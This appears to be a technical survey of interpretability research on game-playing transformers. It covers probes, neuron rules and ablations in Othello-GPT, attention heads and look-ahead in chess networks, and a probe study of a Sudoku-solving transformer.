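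$$C = \frac{|F_{\text{tree}} \cap F_{\text{weights}}|}{|F_{\text{weights}}|}, \qquad J = \frac{|F_{\text{tree}} \cap F_{\text{weights}}|}{|F_{\text{tree}} \cup F_{\text{weights}}|}$$

If the weights point to the three conditions of L5N1393 and the tree uses those three and one more, then $C$ is 1 and $J$ is 3/4. The second measure is needed because a method that listed all 320 features would always get a perfect $C$.

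The trees predicted the neurons' firing better and matched their weights more closely than did the weighted sums or RIPPER, a program that learns if-then rules for when a neuron is on. This result only ranks the methods, and even the trees could overlap only modestly with the weights. The reference list's lenient cut-off also lets in some features by chance. The comparison covers only input weights, so it does not show what a neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires.

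### Removing all the neurons for a pattern

If the trees describe the neurons well enough, the network should still work when the trees' predictions replace the neurons' activations. Singh and colleagues made this replacement for all neurons with $R^2$ above 0.7, one layer after another up to layer 6, and Othello-GPT still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they instead removed the same neurons or set them to their average activation, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The part of the activations that the trees don't capture therefore seems to matter little for predicting legal moves.

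A further experiment tested whether the network uses particular neurons for particular patterns. For each of the 60 squares, the researchers chose two patterns of three squares that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. Both patterns were equally far from the centre of the board. The researchers randomly picked one as the target and used the other as the control. They then set to zero all the neurons that responded to the target pattern, both in positions with only the target pattern and in positions with only the control. Because they zeroed the same neurons in both cases, general damage to the network cannot explain a difference between the two sets of positions.

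The contrast was clearest for the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 area:

| Effect on the move | Target pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in its logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in its probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

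The move lost nearly all its probability ten times as often in positions with the target pattern as in control positions, but the average fall in probability was only twice as large. Across all 60 squares, near-total loss occurred in 5.8% of target positions and 1.5% of control positions. The control positions were also affected, probably because some neurons respond to several patterns for the same square. Even with the target pattern, the move's probability stayed above a tenth of its original value in about two thirds of positions. Singh and colleagues infer that the network also predicts these moves in ways their method does not capture.

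### Why the effects of ablation are small

Ablation has little effect on accuracy partly because of how researchers score the predictions. A common measure counts a prediction as correct if the $K$ highest logits belong to the $K$ legal moves. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, ablation lowered the logit of D1 from 8.56 to 4.05. If the other logits stay the same, this divides the odds of D1 by about 90 ($e^{4.51}$). But the illegal moves had logits of only about 2.19, so the prediction still counted as correct. On this measure, accuracy for the 48 outer squares fell by 0.16 percentage points.

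Redundancy is a more general reason why ablating a single neuron may have little effect. If two neurons can each promote a move strongly enough, removing either one changes little, while removing both may have a large effect. The group ablations lowered the logit by 1.85, roughly ten times the 0.18 that the single ablations imply for a position with ten legal moves. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that such redundancy is normal in language models. Parallel mechanisms complement, duplicate or outweigh one another, and several combinations can be sufficient for a task without any one mechanism being necessary. In such a network, a weak effect from a single ablation does not show whether the neuron matters, since removing a redundant neuron can look the same as removing an idle one.

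Later layers may also compensate for ablated neurons. If the suppressing neurons in layer 7 respond to how strongly earlier layers have promoted a move, they will suppress it less when an ablation weakens that promotion.

In another experiment, Maar changed the input to the last MLP so that it consisted only of the residual stream after layer 0 and the output of the last attention heads. Anything that layers 1 to 6 wrote could then reach the MLP only through those heads. The share of illegal top predictions rose from 0.007% to 0.061%, which is still very low, though F1 for the full set of legal moves fell from 0.993 to 0.961. The pattern neurons' direct contributions to the stream are therefore not essential for choosing one legal move, although the heads may pass on the same information.

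### A bag of heuristics?

The student team's best guess was that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of independent local rules, though they could not rule out that it also contains a single concise algorithm. Their evidence came mainly from how the network computes the board state. The rule of neuron L1N421, which updates three squares below A4, does not carry over to other parts of the board. The contents that a probe decodes for a square often change back and forth between layers 0 and 4, as expected if many unreliable rules pushed the estimate in different directions. The team also found neurons that fire at certain stages of the game regardless of the moves played. These may encode rough expectations, such as that edge squares are more often legal late in the game.

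*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models solve arithmetic problems in a similar way, by combining several unrelated types of rule, each of which responds to certain operand values and promotes matching answers. The paper finds neither a single coherent algorithm nor memorisation of every possible problem.

Whether such findings count against a world model depends partly on the definition. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Melanie Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT encodes the board and uses it, after she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove this. But she expects a world model to be abstract or compressed, and easy to use for answering questions. She compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets by adding circles to circles, rather than to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. The definitions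 of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't restrict how the network computes the state that a probe reads, so a board representation assembled from hundreds of local rules would qualify as a world model.

Mitchell also objects that the network could not adapt to a 10-by-10 board. This is true, but Othello-GPT has no tokens for the 36 extra squares, so it could not play there no matter how it represented the rules. The limitation is therefore little evidence about the network's internal organisation.

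A stronger reply concerns what a transformer can do in one pass. A person follows a game by updating the board after every move. Let $\ell(t)$ be the layer in which the network completes the board after move $t$. An attention head can read from an earlier position only what previous layers have written there. If completing each board required the completed board before it, then

$$\ell(t) \ge \ell(t-1) + 1$$

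and eight layers would be enough for about eight moves, in a game that can last 60. Othello-GPT therefore cannot replay the game move by move. It has to work out the current board from the list of moves and from unfinished boards at earlier positions. Rules that are usually right, with later layers correcting the mistakes, are a sensible way to do so. The argument doesn't prove that no concise parallel method exists, but it does exclude the algorithm that a person would naturally write down.

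The number of rules is weak evidence for a similar reason. Each neuron in an MLP has its own weights, and each square has its own directions in the residual stream, so even a perfectly systematic network would need a separate copy of the check for a line of opposing discs for every place on the board where it applies. A long list of rules can also have a short description, since a few lines of code can generate all 1,036 patterns. Checking whether the list is systematic is therefore more informative than counting its rules.

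For legal moves it largely is, since the neurons cover nearly every pattern that can occur. These rules are not heuristics in the usual sense, because a complete pattern always makes its move legal. L1N421, in contrast, sometimes updates squares incorrectly. The label "heuristics" fits how the network constructs the board better than how it gets from the board to legal moves, and even for the board it may suggest rules that are too tidy. When Maar tested his rules for flips, he kept only the neurons whose rule applied to the latest move and set all the others to their average. The remaining neurons reproduced the network's flips no better than averaging every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons remained. He had classified the neurons by a loose criterion, so the problem may be his particular rules.

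Many local rules can also use the same encoded board. Nanda describes Othello-GPT as having many early circuits that together compute a single world model and many late circuits that each use it. Editing the encoded board reliably changes the predicted moves, and this effect would be less reliable if the pattern neurons computed legality directly from the list of moves. Singh and colleagues did not find a second linear copy of the board, which also supports Nanda's description.

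### Does the network keep all of the board?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raise a separate challenge in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a small number of examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that lead to the same position. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and one without that training scored 0.708. On a test of whether networks give different boards different labels, the transformer trained on Othello scored lower than the one without Othello training (0.624 against 0.843). It was especially likely to treat boards alike if they allowed the same moves.

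In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board. Mamba models, which are not transformers, often output a wrong board that still had the correct set of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks often recover just "enough of" the board to work out the next move, and see the student team's findings as support.

These results are hard to reconcile with probes that read nearly every square of Othello-GPT correctly. However, a probe tests what the activations contain, while further training tests what a network learns most readily from a few examples. Random labels are also hard to learn for a network that represents the board linearly, because two boards that differ in one disc have similar activations. The network will tend to give them the same label even if it encodes both completely. Grouping positions by their legal moves does not rule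 out a full map either, since Beckmann and colleagues found such grouping in their taxi model even though they could decode almost every intersection.

Brittle behaviour would be better evidence against a world model than the number of rules. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves across 1,000 games. This probability rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Either a world model or a set of rules could explain the rise, because errors in a single internal board could also accumulate as more discs flip.

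Comparing training sets is more informative. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after a different opening that led to the same board. The network also produced mostly invalid games once researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not have these weaknesses, and both teams found their rule-following neurons in that network.

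## Attention patterns that follow spatial relations

A neuron can only combine information already in the residual stream at its position. L5N1393 can check a diagonal because earlier layers have gathered the contents of all three squares at the position of the latest move. Only attention heads move information between positions, so if a network connects squares on the same line, its attention patterns may show the connection.

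Whether a spatial relation is visible in an attention pattern depends on what each position in the input stands for. In many chess transformers, each position is a square, so a head that attends from c3 to b1 visibly connects two squares a knight's move apart. In Othello-GPT, each position is a move, so its heads attend across time. A head may attend from the tenth move to the seventh, but the squares of those moves differ from game to game. *RePAIR* (2026) uses a third arrangement, in which each position is a complete chessboard at one point in a game. Attention there alternates from one board to the next, perhaps because the heads follow one of the two players.

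### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a network with 15 layers of 32 heads on 500 million games that an earlier network had played against itself. They picked a square and coloured the board by how much each head attended from it to every other square. Most heads followed the movement of one piece, attending to squares a bishop's, knight's, rook's or king's move away. These patterns hardly change from one board position to another, so a knight head still attends to squares a knight's move away when no knights are left.

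The architecture makes such patterns easy to learn. Besides the usual query $q_i$ and key $k_j$, which depend on the contents of the board, the network has learned vectors $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ for every pair of squares. The attention score, the number that goes into the softmax, is

$$e_{ij} = \frac{(q_i + a_{ij}) \cdot (k_j + b_{ij})}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot b_{ij} + a_{ij} \cdot k_j + a_{ij} \cdot b_{ij}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

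where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The last term is the same on every board, and if it outweighs the others, so is the pattern. The designers gave the network the means to treat each pair of squares differently, but it learned from the games which pairs matter. In a small version of the network, replacing the pairwise vectors with a single vector per square lowered its accuracy at predicting moves from 59.27% to 57.44%. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that doubling the size of this network would gain only about 1.5 points.

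Some heads respond to the current board. One in the first layer attends to the opponent's queen wherever it is, and one in the last layer attends about equally to all the opponent's pieces. Others attend to the pieces that can move to a given square. These heads occur only in the second half of the network, so Monroe and Chalmers suggest that they rely on information about piece movement from earlier layers.

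### What a constant pattern can encode

If a head's pattern is the same on every board, the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are constants, and the board affects the head's output only through the residual streams $x_j$ of the squares it attends to. For c3, a knight head collects information from b1, d1, a2, e2, a4, e4, b5 and d5. Its pattern encodes that these squares are a knight's move from c3, but not whether any of them holds a knight. That information has to travel through the value vectors $W_V x_j$ that the head copies. Because the pattern is constant, its mutual information with the board is zero, $I(A, \text{board}) = 0$, and a probe trained on the pattern alone could do no better than guess the most common contents of each square.

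A constant attention pattern is therefore evidence that the network's structure matches the board's, but it provides no evidence about the current position. Probes can reveal the current position, but not whether the network connects squares on the same line.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built a newer chess transformer that computes the two kinds of information separately. Each attention score is the sum of a geometric part $g_{ij}$, which the network mixes from a stock of learned templates, and a content part $c_{ij}$, the usual product of query and key. Because the softmax exponentiates the sum, the two parts multiply:

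$$A_{ij} \propto e^{g_{ij} + c_{ij}} = e^{g_{ij}}\, e^{c_{ij}}$$

A square receives much attention only if neither the geometric factor nor the content factor is small. In one example, where the head attends from a white rook on c1, the geometric factor is large for squares a rook's move away and the content factor is large for important pieces. Together they make the head attend most to a pinned black knight on c5.

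To measure how much each part varies, the researchers compared attention scores on 30,000 positions from online games:

| Average correlation | Geometric part | Content part |
|---|---|---|
| Same square, different boards | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares, same board | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The geometric part depends mostly on the square, and the content part mostly on the board. The figure of 0.770 is well below 1 because the network chooses its mixture of templates after summarising the whole board. One head's geometric part covers many kinds of movement early in the game but mainly king moves late in the game. Such a pattern contains some information about the current state, but Monroe and colleagues found that it reflects the stage of the game more than the location of individual pieces.

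*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work on transformers trained to solve mazes. That work found linear representations of a maze's connections and "adjacency heads" whose attention respects its layout. Such a model can read a maze as a list of open passages between neighbouring cells. Every maze of a given size has the same neighbouring cells, but the walls between them differ. A head that follows only the open passages must therefore have a pattern that depends on the input and contains information about the particular maze. Heads in a Sudoku model don't need to vary in this way, because the rows, columns and boxes they may follow are the same in every puzzle.

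### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used attention heads to test whether a network considers future moves. They studied a transformer from Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source chess engine, without the engine's search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. From 900,000 puzzles they kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In their main example, moving a white knight to g6 makes sense only because a black pawn has to capture it and a white rook can then give checkmate on h4.

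For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the network's choice. They then copied the activations at one square from the changed board into a run on the original. Copying the activations at the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the landing square of the first move, the next most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

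The researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360 heads by inspecting attention patterns. They suspected that these heads help work out the consequences of the third move. To test this, they changed the heads for the piece that makes the third move, setting attention to its landing square to zero from every square except the one the piece came from. In 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or for a random square, had little effect.

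The rook heads attend to h4 from squares a rook's move away on any board, including boards where no rook could reach h4. If their patterns are nearly constant, as in Monroe and Chalmers's network, then the values must carry whatever makes this attention matter in the example. Presumably the residual stream at h4 already contains something like "a rook may land here", and the rook heads pass it on to the squares the rook would attack.

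The head that mattered most, L12H12, works differently. In 29.8% of puzzles, the strongest of its 4,096 attention weights ran from the first move's landing square to the third move's. Since these squares vary from puzzle to puzzle, the pattern contains information about future moves. Setting this one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that L12H12 also matters for the fifth and seventh moves.

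An attention score depends on two residual streams at once, so the researchers built a probe of the same form. Given the first move's landing square $t_1$, it predicts the third move's landing square $t_3$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(x_y^{T} U^{T} V x_{t_1} + c\right)$$

The learned matrices $U$ and $V$ have the same shapes as a head's key and query matrices. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained network. Jenner and colleagues trained $U$ and $V$ from scratch, so this accuracy shows only that a head could find the third move this way. Showing that L12H12 does so would require comparing its matrices with the probe's.

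The results apply to an unusual set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the first and second moves land on the same square, usually because a player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects are weaker in puzzles without this pattern. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play.

### Heads that follow turns

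Othello-GPT's heads mostly keep track of who made each move. Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads of their eight-layer network by the moves they attend to:

| Layer | Moves by the player to move | Moves by the opponent | Only the first or latest moves | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 25.0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
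| 5 | 62.3% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 49.9% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 12.6% |
| 7 | 10.2% | 11.5% | 28.8% | 49.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 26.5% | 49.2% | 24.2% |

Each layer has eight heads, so each head makes up 12.5% of its layer. In the first six layers, most shares are close to multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that most heads there keep the same type from game to game. "Mine" and "yours" heads, which each follow one player, also appear in a network with only one layer. In the large network they become rare in the last two layers, though some "yours" heads remain in the last. Hazineh and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has largely finished working out the board by the fifth layer.

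A head can follow one player's moves without any information about the board, because the players usually alternate. The latest move is the opponent's, and the one before it was made by the player whose turn it is. A "yours" head therefore attends to moves an even number of steps back, counting the latest move as zero, and a "mine" head attends to moves an odd number of steps back. Forfeited turns could be used to test whether the heads follow the players or only the distance. Othello-GPT has no token for a forfeit, so the sequence shows two moves in a row by the same player, and a head that relied on distance alone would then attend to the wrong player's moves from before the forfeit.

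Maar found an average variance of 0.0007 across 200 games and describes the patterns as almost constant. That variance corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.026, which is small compared with a head's total attention but close to the average share of a single move, which is 0.033 when attention is divided among 30 moves. The patterns may therefore be able to carry more information about the particular game than the variance suggests.

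A fixed attention pattern over moves cannot follow a diagonal, because C3 might be the second move of one game and the fortieth of another. In Othello-GPT, the geometry of the board must therefore be mostly in the OV matrices and in neurons such as L1N421, which connects a move to A4 with the squares below it. In chess transformers, the attention pattern can encode the geometry directly.

Identifying blank squares requires no geometry, and attention heads do it almost entirely without neurons. Nanda and colleagues showed that heads in the first layer write something close to "not blank" for each move they copy. A probe for blank squares was 76.8% accurate just before these heads and 98.9% accurate just after them, before any neuron had acted. The network needs both types of head, since a "mine" head alone would miss every square the opponent had played on.

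### Testing a head against probe directions

Looking at attention patterns doesn't show which features a head responds to or what it copies. Its weight matrices can answer both questions. For a feature $p$ at the position that attends and a feature $q$ at the position it attends to, the QK circuit gives their contribution to the attention score. For an input feature $p_{\text{in}}$, the OV circuit gives the amount that the head writes along an output direction $p_{\text{out}}$:

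$$s(p, q) = p^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, q, \qquad o(p_{\text{in}}, p_{\text{out}}) = p_{\text{out}} \cdot W_O W_V\, p_{\text{in}}$$

All four features can be probe directions, adjusted for LayerNorm as with neurons. A positive $s$ means the two features together increase the head's attention. If both directions in the second formula stand for "D3 is mine", a positive $o$ means the head copies the ownership of D3, and a negative $o$ means the head reverses it.

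As with cosines, the results need a baseline. For random directions of length 1, $s$ averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\|M\|/512$, where $M = W_Q^{T} W_K$ and $\|M\|$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each of these matrices in an Othello-GPT head reads only 64 of the stream's 512 dimensions, so the head cannot respond to a feature that lies entirely outside those dimensions, even if a probe decodes it well.

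He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, carried out such a QK analysis on a smaller Othello network with six layers and a 128-dimensional stream. They used features from sparse autoencoders instead of probe directions. If the two residual streams are approximately sums of features, $x_i \approx \sum_k c_k d_k$ and $x_j \approx \sum_l c'_l d'_l$, the attention score splits into one term for each pair of features:

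$$x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j \approx \sum_k \sum_l c_k\, c'_l\; d_k^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, d'_l$$

They applied this to a second-layer head that attends to the opponent's moves, and examined the attention score from move 14 to move 13. The largest terms in the score paired features marking move 14 as Black's with features marking move 13 as White's. One of the most important features was the position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the transcript that the network adds to the token's embedding. This explains how a head can follow one player with a nearly constant pattern, since a move's place in the transcript normally determines who made it.

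The method explains single scores, but a head's attention depends on how the scores compare:

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = e^{s_{ij} - s_{ik}}$$

A pair of features that adds 5 to the attention score of every earlier move leaves the attention pattern unchanged. He et al. acknowledge that their analysis does not explain the relative strength of scores. Breaking down the difference between two scores instead could address this.

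### Copying the board from earlier moves

The OV test helps to explain how Othello-GPT keeps track of discs that the latest move did not affect. Such a disc keeps its colour, but since the players alternate, it changes from "mine" to "yours" with every move. If $m_s$ is 1 when D3 is "mine" after move $s$ and −1 when it is "yours", and D3 does not flip between moves $s$ and $t$, then

$$m_t = (-1)^{t-s}\, m_s$$

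A head should copy the ownership unchanged from moves an even number of steps back and reverse it from moves an odd number of steps back. Attention weights are never negative, so a head cannot use its attention pattern to reverse the sign for only some of the moves. Two sets of heads with different OV matrices solve this problem.

Maar found this arrangement when he tested the OV matrices against probe directions. "Yours" heads copy ownership and "mine" heads reverse it. The direction for "just flipped" had the largest effect on the ownership that heads wrote, which makes sense because a flip determines who owns a disc at that moment. The heads also attend less to older moves, so the ownership they copy is roughly the disc's ownership when it last flipped. In one game, the network represented D3 incorrectly at move 19, and the second layer's heads corrected it, apparently by using information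 from move 16, when the disc had flipped.

To test how much of the heads' behavior this explains, Maar kept only the residual stream's average value and its components along the "mine", "yours" and "just flipped" directions. He then compared the heads' outputs from this reduced stream with their outputs from the full one. A probe gave the same ownership for both in 81.8% of cases, and in up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. With "just flipped" alone, agreement was 76.8%. Maar regards the account as a rough approximation of a more complicated process.

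He et al. traced a similar case in their network. White had just played move 8, and a third-layer feature represented the state of six squares. One head had copied the state of D2 from move 6 and of C3 from move 8 itself. Another had copied three discs from move 7 and reversed their ownership. For each of these three contributions, a single head supplied slightly more than 100% of the total, while the other heads added almost nothing or slightly reduced it. Together, the three explained only a small part of the feature's activity, but most of the rest came from features with similar meanings.

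This copying is compatible with the limit on replaying a game move by move, because at each layer the heads copy the unfinished boards that earlier layers wrote at earlier moves. Chess should be simpler, because a piece stays on its square until it moves or is captured. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) proposes an algorithm by which a transformer trained on written chess games computes the board.

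### When the OV matrices look random

An earlier attempt to interpret OV matrices in Othello failed. In *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang examined the eigenvalues of these matrices in a single-layer network. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only scales or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Many positive eigenvalues usually indicate a head that copies tokens to the output. Since no square appears twice in a transcript, they expected few positive eigenvalues. They found about as many positive as negative ones, spread out as in a random matrix, and called the result a mystery.

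The result is easier to explain if the heads translate features instead of copying them. Suppose a head reads "a player moved to A4" along a direction $v$ and writes "A4 is not blank" along another direction $u$. Its OV matrix is then $u v^{T}$, whose only possible nonzero eigenvalue is $u \cdot v$. If the two directions are orthogonal, this eigenvalue is also zero, even though the head translates the feature perfectly. So a matrix can make many such translations that cannot be detected from its eigenvalues.

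The comparison with probe directions doesn't have this weakness, because it specifies both the input and the output. Nanda and colleagues used it to find the "blank" signal in the OV matrices of a larger network. Chiu and colleagues did not make that comparison, so their result does not show that the one-layer network's matrices lack structure.

### Predicting the pattern from the task

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) starts with an explanation and derives the attention pattern from it, whereas most accounts of attention heads start with a pattern and look for an explanation. The task is much simpler: predicting the next symbol from a process with three hidden states, each of which tends to produce its own symbol. At every step, the process switches to each of the other two states with probability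 $x$. The best prediction depends on how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. These three probabilities add up to 1, so one can draw them as a point in a triangle.

An ideal observer would update the probabilities after every symbol, using the previous result each time. A single attention layer cannot do this, because it processes all symbols in parallel. It can treat each earlier symbol as a separate piece of evidence. For this process, the equation for doing so simplifies to

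$$\bar r_d = \pi + \sum_{s \le d} (1 - 3x)^{d-s}\, v_{z_s}$$

Here $\pi$ gives each state a probability of one third, and $v_{z_s}$ is the shift that the symbol at position $s$ would cause on its own. The factor $1-3x$ determines how quickly evidence about the hidden state goes out of date. The sum has the same form as the output of an attention head, with a weight for each position multiplied by a vector that depends on the symbol there.

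The theory therefore predicts that attention falls by a constant factor with each step back, whatever the symbols are. With $x = 0.15$, each step back should reduce the weight to 55% of the previous one. The theory also predicts that the OV circuit writes three vectors pointing to the corners of a triangle. The trained network closely matched both predictions. The theory also predicted the intricate shape that the activations form after the attention layer. The researchers saw this shape by plotting the activations along their directions of greatest variance, without training a probe. The MLP then turned it into a shape that closely matches the ideal observer's probabilities.

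In this network, too, the nearly constant attention pattern encodes how fast a symbol's influence fades, while the values carry the symbols of the particular sequence. If $x$ is greater than one third, $1-3x$ is negative and the effect of a symbol changes sign with each step. Piotrowski and colleagues show that a network can handle this by adding the outputs of several specialised heads, much as Othello-GPT uses "mine" and "yours" heads to handle the change of perspective after every move.

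### Is attention an explanation?

Critics of this kind of research often say that "attention is not explanation", partly because a head's output depends on the values as well as the attention weights. If the value at a square is close to zero, even a large weight has hardly any effect. Heads that attend only to the first move of an Othello game may be an example. Chiu and colleagues point to evidence that heads attend to the first move when they have nothing to contribute.

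Another reason is that different patterns can produce the same output. Suppose one changes each weight $A_{ij}$ by a small amount $\delta_j$. The weights still add up to 1 and the output stays the same if

$$\sum_j \delta_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j\, W_V x_j = 0$$

For a head with 64 squares and 32-dimensional values, keeping the output fixed and the attention weights summing to one gives 33 equations for 64 unknowns. The pattern can therefore change in at least 31 independent ways without affecting the output, so an explanation of why the head attends to one square more than another may describe a difference that has no effect.

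Attending to a square is also different from attending to the piece on it, because by the middle of a network, the residual stream at a square such as h4 contains information that earlier heads have moved there from many other squares.

Ablation can show whether an attention pattern affects a model's output. When Jenner and colleagues changed particular attention weights, the network's choice of move changed too. Zeroing a weight puts the head in an unnatural state, because its weights no longer add up to 1. This disturbance cannot explain the effect, since zeroing one weight in L12H12 did more harm than zeroing the other 4,095. OV analysis shows which features a head copies and what it writes. For Othello-GPT's "blank" signal, researchers have identified the attention pattern and the OV output, and have measured the effect on the probe. They also know which squares L12H12 connects and that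 the connection matters, but not exactly what the head copies.

Even a clear ablation result may not show what a head does. Litman, in *Fork around and find out part 2 one head does the summing*, studied a small model from the Chessformer family in 100 positions where its preferred move was a knight fork, a move that attacks two valuable pieces at once. One head has a geometric pattern that closely resembles a knight's move. Removing its output changed the model's first choice in 62 positions, compared with at most 11 for any other head tested. In early tests, the model also used this head for strong knight moves in general but not for forks by pawns, so Litman thinks the head may simply carry information between squares a knight's move apart rather than detect forks. Because the ablation removed the head's entire output, it doesn't show how much of the effect depends on the geometric pattern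 and how much on the part of the head's attention that responds to the pieces.

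## A Sudoku transformer examined with probes, heads and neurons together

Different teams studied Othello-GPT's probes, neurons and heads, often in separately trained networks, so it is hard to tell whether their findings describe a single mechanism. In May 2026 two researchers studied all three in one transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles.

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, some of which start with digits, called clues. The solver fills in the rest so that every row, every column and each of the nine 3-by-3 boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. Players call each of these 27 rows, columns and boxes a unit. The candidates for an empty cell are the digits that do not yet appear in any of its three units.

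### The model and its training

The model's vocabulary has 729 placement tokens, one for every digit in every cell, and a few markers, including one for the end of the clues. Each training transcript lists a puzzle's clues and then the steps of a solving program. The program first fills every naked single, a cell with only one candidate. It then looks for hidden singles, digits with only one possible place left in a row, column or box. If it finds neither, it guesses, and backtracks if the guess leads to a contradiction. When it has several options, it picks one at random, so the model cannot rely on a fixed order.

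The order of the steps in the training solutions makes a large difference. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer of the same dimensions on solutions without guesses. It solved 7.2% of puzzles when the solutions ran from the top left to the bottom right, and 87.2% when they followed the order in which a solver would fill the cells. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) reached 99% with a model that guesses and backtracks.

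The model examined in 2026 has a 576-dimensional residual stream and eight layers, each with eight attention heads and 3,456 MLP neurons. The researchers trained it without dropout on 2.7 million puzzles to predict only what follows the clues. It completed 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles without a mistake.

### Units instead of cells

The researchers trained linear probes on the residual stream at the marker that ends the clues, just before the model makes its first placement. They used 5,120 puzzles for training and 1,280 for testing. From the middle layers, the probes classified cells as filled or empty with perfect accuracy, but they identified the digit in a filled cell only about 80% of the time. Probes for "digit $d$ is present in this row, column or box" were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards for all 243 combinations of unit and digit. Probes for whether a digit was a candidate for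 an empty cell were also almost perfect, but they got worse in the last layer.

The candidate probes show how the two kinds of fact are related. Let $r_d$, $c_d$ and $b_d$ be the directions for "$d$ is present" in a cell's row, column and box. Since $d$ is a candidate only if it is absent from all three, a probe can use the direction

$$p = -(r_d + c_d + b_d)$$

If the directions for different units are orthogonal and equally long, the candidate probes of two cells for the same digit have a cosine of one third for every unit the cells share. But there is another possibility. The stream might record each clue separately, and the probe might add up the 20 other cells in which $d$ would rule out the placement. Two cells then have a cosine of $n/20$, where $n$ is the number of these cells they have in common. The two accounts differ most for cells that share no unit but whose boxes lie side by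 side (in the same band) or one above the other (in the same stack):

| Relation between the two cells | Predicted from units | Predicted from separate clues | Measured at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same box, and same row or column | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Only one unit in common | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 to 0.34 |
| Same band or stack, no unit in common | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

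The measured cosines fit the units much better.

The same account can explain why the cell probes reached 80%. A digit in a filled cell must be present in the cell's row, column and box, so a probe that knows only about units can discard every digit missing from one of them and guess among the rest. Suppose each other cell holds a clue with probability $p$. A wrong digit survives if two clues (when one of them lies in both the box and the row or column) or three clues happen to cover all three units, and the two cases are equally common:

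$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p^3, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1-(1-q)^9}{9q}$$

This gives 81% with 24 randomly placed clues and 76% with 27. The cell probes may therefore have found only the consequences of what the stream records about units, rather than a record of individual cells.

The researchers conclude that the rules of Sudoku, rather than the way the puzzle is presented, shaped the model's representation. The presentation probably matters too, because the probed vector has to summarise the whole grid in 576 dimensions, which is fewer than the 729 facts about digits in cells but more than the 243 about digits in units. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, examined a recurrent Sudoku solver, which passes its activations through the same layers many times and has a separate position for every cell. A linear probe on that model read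 a cell's digit with 98.9% accuracy.

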